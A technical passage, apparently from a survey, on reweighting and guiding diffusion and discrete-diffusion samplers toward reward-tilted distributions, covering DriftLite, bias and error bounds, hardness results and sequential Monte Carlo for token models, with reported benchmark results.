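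Oh and colleagues gave each method 1,000 reward evaluations, and their method used half of them on the starting noise. The clearest gain was on prompts for large numbers of objects. The average counting error, which also served as the reward, was 1.7 with parallel tempering, 2.5 with the best of four separate chains and 3.3 with the twisted diffusion sampler, which starts from ordinary noise. On prompts with smaller numbers, parallel tempering had an error of 0.96, worse than the 0.64 of a method with untempered chains. Results for placing objects in specified boxes were also mixed. On complex layouts, ImageReward rose from 1.03 with the twisted diffusion sampler to 1.41, but overlap with the requested boxes fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. Each group contained only 20 to 30 prompts.

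### Replacing weights with drift

The amount of reweighting depends on the drift, which we can choose. *DriftLite* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the drift during the run so that the particles' weights stay nearly equal.

Let ρ̂_t be the intermediate tilted distribution, and let a_t(x) be the rate at which the log-weight grows in some sampler that targets it. Now add an extra drift u_t(x). By itself, the extra drift would change the density at the rate −∇·(u_t ρ̂_t). Reweighting cancels this change if the log-weight grows by an additional

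h_t = ∇·(u_t ρ̂_t)/ρ̂_t = ∇·u_t + u_t·(s_t + ∇r_t)

The weighted particles therefore follow ρ̂_t for any choice of u_t. The free coefficient χ_t in the log-weight equation corresponds to the special case u_t = χ_t∇r_t.

Only differences in log-weight matter, so the weights stay equal if a_t + h_t has the same value everywhere. The average of h_t under ρ̂_t is zero, so that value must be ā_t, the average of a_t. If u_t is the gradient of a function φ_t, the condition becomes a Poisson equation:

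∇·(ρ̂_t ∇φ_t) = −ρ̂_t (a_t − ā_t)

The right-hand side describes where reweighting would add or remove probability, and the solution is a flow that carries that probability from where it would be removed to where it would be added. Ren and colleagues prove that exactly one gradient field does this on a bounded region where the density stays above a positive minimum.

For example, suppose ρ̂_t is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and variance ½, and a_t(x) = x. Reweighting alone would give more weight to particles further to the right. A constant drift of u_t = ½ moves all the particles to the right instead. This drift adds h_t = −(x − m) to a_t, so the total rate is m for every particle and the weights stay equal.

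In high dimensions nobody can solve the Poisson equation at every step. DriftLite looks for an approximate solution among combinations of a few known vector fields:

u_t = θ₁∇r_t + θ₂s_t + θ₃f_t

Here f_t is the drift of the process that turns data into noise, and is usually a multiple of x. Each field contributes a term h_i to the log-weight rate, so the total rate is a_t + θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + θ₃h₃. There are two ways to choose the coefficients.

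*Variance-controlling guidance* minimises the variance of the total rate across particles. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution satisfies the linear system

Σ_j E[h_i h_j] θ_j = −E[(a_t − ā_t) h_i]

The sampler estimates the averages from its current weighted particles. In the Gaussian example with reward r_t = x, the gradient ∇r_t is 1 and h₁ is −2(x − m). Then E[h₁²] = 2 and −E[(a_t − ā_t)h₁] = 1, so θ₁ = ½, which is the exact solution.

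*Energy-controlling guidance* approximates the Poisson equation more directly. It writes φ_t as a combination of functions φ_i and minimises

E[½‖∇φ_t‖² − (a_t − ā_t)φ_t]

This also leads to a small linear system, with entries E[∇φ_i·∇φ_j] on the left and E[(a_t − ā_t)φ_i] on the right. Setting up the system requires no second derivatives, although the weights still contain ∇·u_t. But one of the functions is log ρ_t itself, and most diffusion models supply only its gradient.

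The linear system has at most three unknowns and takes negligible time to solve. Most of the added computation is in evaluating the fields and their derivatives, including the divergence of the score, which random probes can estimate. Ren and colleagues report a moderate increase in run time over guidance without weights. The method requires a reward with second derivatives, but it does not differentiate through the diffusion model to fit the drift.

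The first test of DriftLite used a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 30 dimensions, where the exact score is known. The task was to sharpen the distribution by raising its density to a power. Each run used 8,192 particles and resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below 90%. Guidance alone gave biased samples, and guidance with ordinary weights lost modes. Both versions of DriftLite reduced the variance of the log-weight rate by several orders of magnitude. The effective sample size stayed stable throughout the run, and the samples covered the correct modes. DriftLite also needed fewer particles than the other methods to reach a given accuracy. Tilting the same mixture by a quadratic reward gave similar results.

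With a learned score, Ren and colleagues used the variance-controlling version of DriftLite. They tested it on a cluster of 13 particles with Lennard-Jones forces, a standard test system, sampling at a temperature 2.5 times lower than that of the training data. The sliced Wasserstein distance to reference simulations was 0.60 for guidance alone, 0.52 with ordinary weights and 0.10 with DriftLite. The distribution of distances between particles has a third peak that is almost absent at the training temperature, and only DriftLite reproduced it.

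DriftLite's gain was smaller in its largest test, which tilted the protein-structure model Boltz-2 towards physically valid complexes of a protein and a small molecule. The unmodified model produced valid structures 37% of the time, and Feynman–Kac steering, which does not use the reward's gradient, reached 38%. Guidance with ordinary weights reached 84% and DriftLite 86%, so most of the improvement came from guidance with a physics-based reward. DriftLite reduced the number of bond-angle errors from 98 to 61, though both figures varied widely over three runs.

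An extra drift cannot replace resampling in every case. When probability has to shift between two well-separated modes, the drift given by the Poisson equation carries it through the nearly empty region between them. Flow is density times speed, so the speed there must be enormous. Resampling avoids the crossing by deleting a particle in one mode and copying one in the other. If the reward is flat within each mode, its gradient is zero where the particles are and adds nothing to the drift. It is much easier to shift the probability early in the run, while noise still joins the modes, but this requires an intermediate reward that already differs between them.

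## When the weighted samples are unbiased, and what breaks this

Papers on weighted sampling often describe their results as unbiased, and the word can refer to three different claims.

One claim is an identity about infinitely many trajectories. Sabour and colleagues prove that for any quantity h measured on finished samples,

average of h under the tilted distribution = E[exp(A₁) h(x₁)] / E[exp(A₁)]

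Both expectations are over all trajectories of the guided SDE in continuous time. In practice, a sampler replaces each with an average over N particles.

Taken separately, these two averages are unbiased for every N, even N = 1. The mean of exp(A₁) estimates Z, and the mean of exp(A₁) h(x₁) estimates Z times the tilted average. Resampling keeps them unbiased if the sampler multiplies them by a running product of the mean weights. A particle with weight w receives w/w̄ copies on average, where w̄ is the mean weight in the batch, so multiplying by w̄ restores its original contribution.

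Samplers usually report the ratio of the two averages. This is the self-normalised average, which is biased for finite N and only *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the right answer as N grows. The two-mode example from the first section, with a rare mode that has 1% of the probability and a reward of 3, shows how large the bias can be when a sampler reweights finished samples:

| Particles per batch | Rare mode's estimated share, averaged over many batches |
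|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 14.8% |
| 1,000 | 16.6% |
| Infinitely many | 16.9% |

The second column also gives the probability that a single particle drawn from the batch in proportion to its weight belongs to the rare mode. One particle drawn this way from a finite batch is therefore not an exact sample from the tilted distribution. The Stable Diffusion XL sampler that saved one image from each batch of 64 has this kind of bias, and running more batches does not remove it.

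Averaging the results of a million batches of eight gives 5.8% with very little random error, but the correct value is 16.9%. Weighting each batch by its estimate of Z, which is its mean weight, corrects this. A batch of eight with one rare sample has a mean weight of 3.4, so it counts 3.4 times as much as a batch with none. The numerators and denominators are then averaged separately, and the combined estimate converges to the correct value.

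An unbiased estimate can still be useless. Sabour and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate of Z can be exponentially large and hard to measure. Almost every run then gives a value far too low, and an occasional enormous value makes the average correct.

### Choices that change the target

All three claims can hold for the wrong distribution. Several choices change which distribution the weights target, and if that is the wrong one, adding particles brings the results closer to it.

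The particles must start either from a density proportional to ρ₀ exp(r₀), which is ordinary noise if r₀ is zero, or from ordinary noise with each log-weight set to r₀(x₀). If r₀ is not zero and the particles start from ordinary noise with log-weights of zero, then with the path-probability ratio each trajectory counts in proportion to exp(r(x₁) − r₀(x₀)). This penalises promising starting points, just as steering by the value function from untilted noise does.

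At the end of the run, r₁ must equal r. A sampler that scores predictions throughout the run must therefore score the finished sample itself and update its weight accordingly.

The weights must also match the drift that the sampler uses. In the earlier example, with one-dimensional standard Gaussian data, reward x and intermediate reward t x, the tilted mean is 1. If the sampler applies full guidance, 2ε∇r_t, but computes the log-weight with the formula for half strength, the weighted mean converges to 1.40 at a constant noise level of 1 and to 1.85 at a constant noise level of 10. Rescaling the guidance gradients or switching guidance off partway causes the same kind of error if the weights are not changed to match. The path-probability ratio makes this error easy to avoid because its g is whatever vector the sampler added. With this ratio, clipping a large guidance gradient is harmless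 if the clipped vector is also used in the weight.

Clipping the weights themselves changes the target, as the Stable Diffusion XL experiments showed. Keeping only the highest-scoring particles, as Sabour and colleagues do in their text-to-image experiments, changes it more, and larger batches move the output further from the tilted distribution. In the two-mode example, the rare mode's correct share is 17%, but the best of 100 samples belongs to it 63% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost always does.

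The tilted distribution exists only if the average of exp(r) under the base distribution is finite. For a standard Gaussian base and the reward r(x) = c x², this requires c < ½. The weights have finite variance only if the average of exp(2r) is also finite, which requires c < ¼. At c = 0.3, the tilted distribution exists and has variance 2.5, and reweighting converges to it, but the weights have infinite variance and rare, huge weights dominate the estimates. A continuous reward on images with a fixed range of pixel values is bounded, so both averages are finite at t = 1. At earlier times the Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an intermediate reward that scores the noisy sample directly could still make either average infinite.

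Computing the log-weights also requires short time steps and, at most guidance strengths, the Laplacian of the intermediate reward. In high dimensions, samplers estimate the Laplacian with random probes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and z is a vector of random signs, then zᵀHz equals the Laplacian on average. Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models*, point out that even an unbiased estimate of the Laplacian gives biased weights, because the sampler exponentiates the log-weight. Zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance v in the log-weight multiplies the expected weight by exp(v/2). If the noise has variance 2 for one particle and 0.2 for another, the first particle's expected weight is inflated about 2.5 times as much as the second's.

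More probes or shorter steps reduce this error. Wen and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts half the estimated noise variance from each log-weight increment. They used it only in their largest molecular test and noticed no effect elsewhere.

### When the flow map is inexact

The general log-weight equation remains correct even when the prediction of the finished sample is poor, because it holds for any smooth r_t that starts at zero and ends at r. The integral formula, which averages the predicted reward over the run, becomes incorrect when the prediction is poor.

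Let R̂_t(x) be the reward of the endpoint that a learned, imperfect flow map predicts from x. With r_t = t R̂_t and half-strength guidance, the general equation becomes

dA_t/dt = R̂_t + t(∂_t R̂_t + b_t·∇R̂_t)

The bracket is the rate at which the predicted reward changes along a trajectory of the base ODE. It is zero for an exact flow map, and the integral formula leaves it out. Using the denoiser as if it were a flow map is an extreme case. In the Gaussian example with noise level 1, the general equation still gives the correct mean of 1, while the integral formula gives 0.82. Without noise, the integral formula gives 0.62.

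A sampler with an inexact flow map can still estimate the bracket by moving a short distance along the ODE and predicting again, but this requires extra network evaluations. The path-probability ratio avoids the problem because it uses only the values of r_t at the ends of each step.

### When the learned score fits no path of densities

The log-weight equation assumes the continuity equation for ρ_t, which a trained network satisfies only approximately. Wen and colleagues analyse the consequences using an *energy-based* model. Its network outputs a single number E_t(x), the energy, which defines a density p_t proportional to exp(−E_t) and a score −∇E_t. An ordinary score network outputs a vector at each point, and these vectors need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no density p_t with that score.

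Even when the model is parameterized by an energy, training can make each density p_t roughly right at its own time without ensuring that the SDE carries the density at one time to the density at another. The true density ρ_t, the energy's density p_t and the density of the SDE's samples are identical for a perfect model, but all three can differ for a learned one.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a sampler with half-strength guidance aims at p_t exp(r_t). Without assuming the continuity equation, the log-weight rate is

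dA_t/dt = ∂_t r_t + b_t·∇r_t + [∂_t log p_t + ∇·b_t + b_t·∇log p_t]

The bracket measures how far p_t is from obeying the continuity equation. The usual weight formula omits this term, an error that Wen and colleagues call *path-tracking error*. The error exists even without a reward. The usual weights are then all equal, so the output has the density that the SDE produces instead of p₁. Adding particles doesn't fix this, because the term is missing from every particle's weight.

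Correcting the path still leaves *endpoint mismatch*, the difference between p₁ and the distribution the user wanted to tilt. Suppose the rare mode should have 1% of the probability before tilting but has only 0.5% in the model. Tilting the model perfectly then gives the mode 9% instead of the correct 17%. Training on scores alone is prone to this mistake because, at low noise, the score inside a well-separated mode does not depend on how much probability the mode holds.

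The *energy-based Feynman–Kac corrector* of Wen and colleagues addresses both errors. The user prescribes any smooth path of densities proportional to exp(−Φ_t), and the particles move with drift −f_t − 2ε_t∇Φ_t, where f_t is again the drift of the noising process, which also sets the noise level ε_t. The log-weight then follows

dA_t/dt = −∂_tΦ_t − ∇·f_t + f_t·∇Φ_t + ε_t(‖∇Φ_t‖² − ΔΦ_t)

This formula requires the time derivative ∂_tΦ_t, which an energy network can provide but a score network cannot, and it requires no relation between Φ_t and the continuity equation. In continuous time and with infinitely many particles, the weighted samples follow the prescribed path exactly.

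To remove endpoint mismatch, the path must end at the right place. If a known *reference energy* E_ref describes the true distribution, as it does for molecules with a physical force field, one can choose

Φ_t = E_t − r_t + κ_t(E_ref − E₁)

where κ_t rises from 0 to 1. The learned energy guides the particles early on, and the reference energy fully replaces it by the end. To sharpen the distribution by raising it to a power γ, one multiplies both energy terms by γ.

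Wen and colleagues tested the two corrections on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 30 dimensions, with deliberate errors in the model's means and variances. With reward tilting, the error in the sample mean was 63 when they corrected only the path, 8.7 when they corrected only the endpoint, and 1.0 when they corrected both. All three samplers used the variance-controlling drift from the previous section.

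They also trained a model of alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule, at 800 kelvin and sampled it at 300 kelvin. Two dihedral angles describe how its backbone twists, and the molecule spends most of its time in a few stable ranges of these angles, called basins. The distances in the table are total variation distances to reference simulations at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Sampler | Dihedral angles | Error in basin populations | Energy |
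|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model at 800 K | 0.301 | 0.170 | 0.673 |
| Corrected path, model's own endpoint, 300 K | 0.506 | 0.166 | 0.466 |
| Corrected path and endpoint, 300 K | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The model was poor even at its training temperature, and the reference energy made up for most of its errors. The table measures only the effect of the endpoint, because the researchers left out the usual weights, which were numerically unstable on this molecule. The pretrained model still matters, since on a cluster of 13 Lennard-Jones particles, a standard sampler that used the reference energy without the model failed to sample the target accurately with the same number of sampler particles.

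Correcting the endpoint took 1.1 to 3.6 times as long as correcting the path alone. The slowdown relative to plain sampling is larger, because correcting the path already requires second derivatives of the energy. In the molecular tests, the sampler evaluates the reference energy at a point between the noisy sample and the denoiser's prediction, because atoms in the noisy sample can overlap and produce enormous energies. It also replaces particles whose predicted energy is extreme, which truncates the target slightly. For alanine tetrapeptide, a 42-atom molecule, the researchers designed the schedule κ_t by hand.

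Images have no reference energy, and users generally want to tilt the model's own distribution, so endpoint mismatch is not an error. Path-tracking error still affects the log-weight equation. Weights computed from the path-probability ratio avoid this error for reward tilting, because they tilt whatever distribution the unguided sampler produces, even if the network's score is not the score of any density.

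Molecular modellers can also use the general path weight from *ATLAS* to target a reference energy without an energy-based network. However, they would still need an estimate of the intermediate densities to resample effectively during the run.

### Errors that remain with infinitely many particles

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, bound all of these errors together. For N particles and steps of length h, the typical error in an estimated average is at most

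C₁/√N + C₂ · (error in the starting noise) + C₃√h + C₄ · (score error) + C₅ · (error in the potentials)

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. The error in the potentials is zero if their product is exactly exp(r), as in Feynman–Kac steering. The starting error arises in diffusion models that run the noising process for a finite time and then replace its result with pure Gaussian noise. The straight-line mixture is exactly Gaussian at t = 0, so it has no starting error.

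The bound applies to the mean and variance of the samples as well as to bounded quantities. It assumes that the potentials have an upper limit and that the learned score pulls distant points back towards the centre. Its constants depend on how quickly the effect of earlier errors fades, and they can be large, so the bound can't be used to choose the number of particles.

Strasman and colleagues illustrate the result with a mixture of four Gaussians for which they know every score and step probability. With exact steps, the error fell at a rate of about 1/√N. With approximate steps or a perturbed score, it fell at first and then levelled off. When they perturbed a single step, an early error affected the result less than a late one, because the steps after the early error partly erased it. *A perturbation theory for Feynman-Kac models and their particle interpretations* (2026) proves a related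 result for tracking a hidden state from a stream of measurements. Under its conditions, the error from an approximate model stays below a fixed limit however long the stream runs.

The bound averages the score error over the trajectories that the guided sampler should follow, and this average can be much larger than the average over the training data. If the reward favours one sample in 10,000, a network can be inaccurate on all the favoured samples and still have a low training loss.

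Even without guidance, a low training loss is weak evidence that a model's samples match its data. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward between 0 and 1 that is at most η somewhere in the space. It proves that for any positive training error, however small, some velocity field has that error yet generates samples whose average reward is barely above η, whatever the average reward of the data. In the paper's construction, a small early error pushes trajectories into regions that training almost never covers. Errors there add almost nothing to the loss, so the velocity field can carry the samples anywhere.

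A guarantee exists if the velocity error is at most δ everywhere, including places that training never visits. Beltran-Velez and colleagues show that the average reward is then off by at most

δ L_r (e^(L_v) − 1)/L_v

Here L_r and L_v limit how fast the reward and the true velocity change with position. For δ = 0.01, L_r = 10 and L_v = 2, the bound is 0.32, almost a third of the reward's range. Rewards that depend on fine details have a large L_r, since a few pixels can decide whether a hand looks right. These results apply to the base model sampled with the ODE. Weights that tilt the base model's output carry over any errors in that output.

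### How the cost depends on the intermediate reward

Even if the target is right, the sampler may need an impractical number of particles. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) relates this number to the quality of the intermediate reward. Its proofs concern text that a language model generates in T steps, each adding a token or a sentence.

A function V̂ scores unfinished texts and plays the role of exp(r_t). The ideal V̂, the exponential of the value function, stays the same on average from one step to the next. An approximate V̂ has *Bellman error* ε if its value and its average value one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. A constant L limits the factor by which V̂ can change in a single step.

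Zhu and Lu consider every algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling continuations and scoring unfinished texts. To come within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the tilted distribution in the worst case, such an algorithm needs time of at least order

- L^(2T/3) if V̂ can be arbitrarily inaccurate;
- (1+ε)^(2T/3) if its Bellman error is at most ε.

For T = 100 and L = 2, the first expression is about 10²⁰, and the second is about 570 for ε = 0.1 and 1.9 for ε = 0.01. The exponential growth disappears when ε is of order 1/T, because (1 + 1/T)^T never exceeds e.

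Sequential Monte Carlo achieves polynomial cost in this regime. Zhu and Lu prove that one particle drawn at the end is within δ of the tilted distribution if

N ≥ L⁶ T (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For T = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 32,000 particles with a perfect V̂, 12 million with ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ with ε = 0.1. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so they are more useful for showing how the required number of particles scales than for choosing N.

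A method that needs less computation generates a single text, choosing each next step in proportion to its base probability times V̂. Its error is at most 2Tε, and extra computation doesn't reduce that error without a correction. One such correction repeatedly generates complete texts and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes the samples converge to the tilted distribution. The computation this takes grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas sequential Monte Carlo's grows in proportion to 1/δ. However, it grows faster with text length than sequential Monte Carlo's does.

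The number of steps in a diffusion model is arbitrary, so ideally a bound would not depend on it. With a smooth intermediate reward, halving the step length roughly halves the error per step, and only the accumulated error along the path matters. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026) proves bounds that control the accumulated Bellman error along diffusion paths, with constants independent of the number of steps. The accumulated error can still be large if the predicted reward is poor.

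### Rewards that are provably hard to tilt

For some combinations of base model and reward, it is probably impossible to compute a good intermediate reward. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) studies reconstruction from noisy linear measurements, where the reward is the log-likelihood of the measurements. The proof uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

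Each data point encodes a random string s together with f(s), so generating data only requires picking s and computing f(s). But if the measurement reveals f(s), a correct reconstruction must contain a string that f maps to that value, so a fast sampler would invert f. A network of reasonable size must also be able to represent the score at every noise level, so the construction encodes f(s) in tiny shifts of a finely spaced grid, and these shifts disappear under moderate noise.

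No algorithm can solve this reconstruction problem in polynomial time if one-way functions exist. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, reconstruction takes time exponential in the number of measurements, and generating unconditional samples until one matches the measurements is close to the best possible method. Gupta and colleagues note that sequential Monte Carlo would also need exponentially many particles.

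Tilting can be hard even when the reward depends on a single direction. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows this with a base distribution that is uniform over all vectors x with entries −1 or 1 and has a score that is easy to compute exactly. Given whole numbers a₁, …, a_d, the reward is −C(a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d)² with a large C. Samples from the tilted distribution then split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, if such a split exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so a fast sampler would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. The proof needs exponentially large coefficients and doesn't rule out a sampler whose running time grows with their size.

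Both hardness results use distributions built to defeat every algorithm, and real images or molecules may be much easier. Some rewards are easy for every base distribution with bounded support. For a linear reward v·x, the tilted distribution has its own exact score at each time. On the straight-line path, the calculation by Moitra and colleagues becomes

ŝ_t(x) = v/t + s_t(x + (1−t)² v/t)

For a linear reward, the sampler can tilt exactly without weights or extra particles by evaluating the pretrained score at a shifted point and adding a constant. It can also handle the reward ½(v·x)², because exp(½(v·x)²) is the average of exp(z v·x) over standard Gaussian z. The sampler can draw z from a suitable distribution and then sample from the model tilted by the linear reward z v·x.

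A later paper by the same researchers, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), extends this to any sufficiently regular convex reward that depends on only k directions. The method bounds the reward from above with a smooth combination of its tangent planes. The exponential of this bound is a sum of exponentials of linear rewards, so the method can sample from the distribution tilted by the bound. It then rejects some samples to correct for the gap between the bound and the reward. The running time is polynomial in the dimension of the data but exponential in k. Both papers assume an exact score, and how score errors affect these algorithms is an open question.

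Rewards that peak at a chosen value are concave, and tilting toward them remains hard in general, even when the reward varies along only one direction. Moitra and colleagues make the problem easy by replacing the KL penalty, which keeps the result close to the base model, with a penalty on the distance each sample moves. The solution is to draw x from the base model and move it to the point y that maximises r(y) − λ‖y − x‖². In their example, the base distribution has modes at −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. Tilting shifts probability from the left mode to the right one, whereas the distance penalty moves a sample at −2 to 0, between the modes, where the base model almost never generates samples.

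## Tilting models that generate discrete tokens

Text, proteins and DNA are sequences of *tokens*, symbols from a fixed vocabulary such as word fragments, amino acids or nucleotides. A token can't change gradually into another, so a model of such sequences has no velocity or score. *Discrete diffusion* models use random jumps between sequences instead of smooth motion. The tilted distribution is defined the same way and trajectories can still have weights, but guidance has to change how often each jump happens.

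### Generation by random jumps

The most common noising process for text replaces tokens with a mask symbol, one position at a time, until only masks are left. Some models substitute random tokens instead. Generation reverses the masking, starting from the fully masked sequence. On the simplest schedule, each position is still masked at time t with probability 1−t. This requires a masked position to turn into a token at rate 1/(1−t), so it does so with probability dt/(1−t) in a short time dt. The network takes the tokens already present as input and predicts a probability p(a) for each token a at that position, so the jump to a has rate p(a)/(1−t).

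Write Q_t(x→y) for the base model's jump rate from sequence x to sequence y. The probability of each sequence then follows the forward Kolmogorov equation, the discrete counterpart of the continuity equation:

∂_t ρ_t(x) = Σ_y [Q_t(y→x) ρ_t(y) − Q_t(x→y) ρ_t(x)]

Masking removes one earlier difficulty. All trajectories start from the same fully masked sequence, so there is no starting noise to tilt.

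Real samplers take finite steps and fill several positions at once, choosing each token independently of the others. This lowers text quality when there are few steps. As in the continuous case, path-probability weights don't correct this.

### The log-weight of a jumping particle

*Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) sets out an exact form of guidance that works through the jump rates. Suppose a guided sampler uses rates Q′ where the base model uses Q. The weight again compares how probable a trajectory is under the two samplers. *Neural Continuous-Time Markov Chain* (2026) builds this probability from how long the particle waits in each state and where it jumps next. If Λ(x) is the total rate of leaving x, the particle stays there for a short time dt with probability exp(−Λ dt), and each jump contributes a factor Q(x→y). Dividing the base probability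 by the guided one and adding an intermediate reward that starts at zero gives

A_t = r_t(x_t) + ∫₀ᵗ (Λ′ − Λ) du + Σ log[Q(x→y)/Q′(x→y)]

where the sum runs over the jumps so far. *Gradient Discrete Schrodinger Bridge Matching for Peptide Generation* (2026) proves the path ratio as Girsanov's formula for jump processes.

The integral changes continuously while the particle waits to jump. If guidance has raised the total jump rate, waiting is less likely under the guided sampler than under the base model, so a waiting particle gains weight. The sum changes only at jumps, and it lowers the particle's weight when guidance has made that jump more frequent. An SDE proposal must keep the base model's noise level, but a jump proposal can have a different total rate, as long as it gives a positive rate to every jump the base model can make.

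### One masked position and two tokens

Suppose a sentence has one masked position left. The base model predicts "tea" with probability ¾ and "coffee" with probability ¼, and the rewards are 0 for tea and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for coffee. The tilt multiplies coffee's probability by 3 and leaves tea's unchanged. Dividing both by the normalising constant Z = ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5 then gives each word a probability of ½.

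The table compares three samplers. The rates are multiples of 1/(1−t), and s is the time at which the word appears.

| Sampler | Rate to tea | Rate to coffee | Weight of tea | Weight of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | ¾ | ¼ | 1 | 3 |
| Coffee rate tripled | ¾ | ¾ | 1/√(1−s) | 1/√(1−s) |
| Even split, same total | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With base rates, the path ratio is 1 and the weight is just exp(r).

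Tripling the coffee rate raises the total rate from 1/(1−t) to 1.5/(1−t). While the position stays masked, the log-weight grows at the rate 0.5/(1−t), reaching ½ log(1/(1−s)) if the position is filled at time s. A jump to coffee then adds the reward log 3 and subtracts log 3 for the tripled rate, so the jump leaves the weight unchanged. The two words come out equally often, as they should. But a particle filled at s = 0.5 has weight 1.4 and one filled at s = 0.99 has weight 10, whichever word it holds. The effective sample size is 75% of the particle count, the same as with the base rates. With a coffee reward of log 9 and a ninefold coffee rate, the weights would have infinite variance, while the base rates would give an effective sample size of 43%.

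In the last row the total rate is unchanged, so the integral is zero. A jump to tea adds log(¾ ÷ ½) = log 1.5, and a jump to coffee adds log 3 + log(¼ ÷ ½), which is also log 1.5, so every particle has weight Z = 1.5. These rates are Doob's h-transform, which corresponds to giving the masked sentence an intermediate reward equal to its value function, log 1.5, instead of 0.

### Discrete Feynman–Kac correctors

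Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, derive guided rates and weights for any sequence model of this kind. For reward tilting, the rates are

Q′_t(x→y) = Q_t(x→y) exp(r_t(y) − r_t(x))

The tripled coffee rate is an example. At every jump the change in reward cancels the log of the rate ratio, which leaves only continuous growth:

dA_t/dt = ∂_t r_t(x) + Λ′_t(x) − Λ_t(x)

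This equation uses only the rates and the reward, so it doesn't require an estimate of ρ_t. However, computing Λ′ requires the reward of every sequence one jump away. For a protein, that means 20 reward evaluations for each position the sampler might fill. The reward model must also accept partly masked sequences.

With a single particle, the method reduces to exact guidance without weights. Hasan and colleagues compared the weighted method with exact guidance alone on the protein model DPLM-650M, using two rewards, the sequence's log-likelihood under another protein model and its predicted thermostability. They also ran Feynman–Kac steering, which keeps the base rates and relies only on weights.

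| Sampler | Likelihood reward | Diversity | Thermostability reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −4.33 | 0.77 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | −2.77 | 0.62 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| Guided rates, no weights | −1.88 | 0.76 | −0.61 | 0.79 |
| Guided rates and weights | −1.66 | 0.71 | −0.53 | 0.76 |

Guiding the rates accounted for most of the improvement in the likelihood reward, but adding the weights helped more for thermostability. These averages don't show whether any sampler reached the tilted distribution.

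Lee, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, had used weights for a related purpose, to correct guided samplers whose samples don't follow the intended distribution.

### Proposals that take the reward into account

With a proposal q, each finite step multiplies the weight by exp(r_{t+h}(x′) − r_t(x)) p(x′|x)/q(x′|x), as in the continuous case. Ou, Pani and Li (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, show that the update varies least if

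q(x′|x) ∝ p(x′|x) exp(r_{t+h}(x′))

The update is then the same for every x′. Normalising this proposal exactly would require computing the reward of every possible next sequence, so the proposal is approximated in two ways.

An approximation makes it possible to use gradients with discrete tokens. Many reward models are neural networks that represent a token as a vector with a single 1 but also accept other real numbers. Differentiating the reward with respect to this vector gives a rough estimate, from one evaluation, of how much each possible token would change the reward. The proposal multiplies the token probabilities by the exponentials of these estimates, and the weight corrects for the error in them. The alternative is to train a second network as the proposal by minimising the variance of the log-weight, which requires new training for every reward.

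Ou and colleagues tested both on generating toxic text, which the base model MDLM produced 0.8% of the time. With eight particles, proposals from the base model gave 27% toxic text, gradient proposals 95% and the trained proposal 100%. The best of eight independent samples was toxic 6% of the time. The weights also kept the text fluent. Gradient proposals with a single particle raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 121 to 217. With eight weighted particles, it rose only to 132. The trained proposal made the text less varied, lowering the share of distinct word pairs from 92% to 81%.

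Many recent text models start by filling the positions where the network is most confident, rather than going in random order. The ratio p/q then has no simple formula, and Ou and colleagues derive a separate treatment for this case.

### Nested sequential Monte Carlo

A reward without usable gradients calls for another way to approximate the best proposal. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, try several next steps for each particle:

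1. Draw M candidates x′ from the base model.
2. Give each candidate the inner weight ψ(x′)/ψ(x), where ψ is the average of exp(λr) over K sampled completions.
3. Keep one candidate, chosen with probability proportional to its inner weight.
4. Multiply the particle's own weight by the average inner weight.

For example, if two candidates have inner weights 1 and 3, the particle continues with the second 75% of the time, and the particle's weight doubles in either case. The candidates require no extra evaluations of the diffusion model, because one evaluation gives the probabilities of all tokens.

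The division by ψ(x) is essential. The nested SMC algorithm in the 2025 tutorial on inference-time alignment left it out, so the algorithm counts the predicted reward again at every step and does not sample from the tilted distribution even with infinitely many particles.

A *fully adapted* variant evaluates the candidates before it resamples the particles, so copies of a promising particle can continue with different candidates instead of starting out identical.

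The main test steered MDLM towards toxic continuations of 100 tokens, with four particles, eight candidates per particle, four completions per estimate and λ = 10. Each method produced 150 texts:

| Method | Toxic texts |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% |
| Best of several independent samples | 2.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with base proposals | 25% |
| Nested | 39% |
| Nested, fully adapted | 40% |

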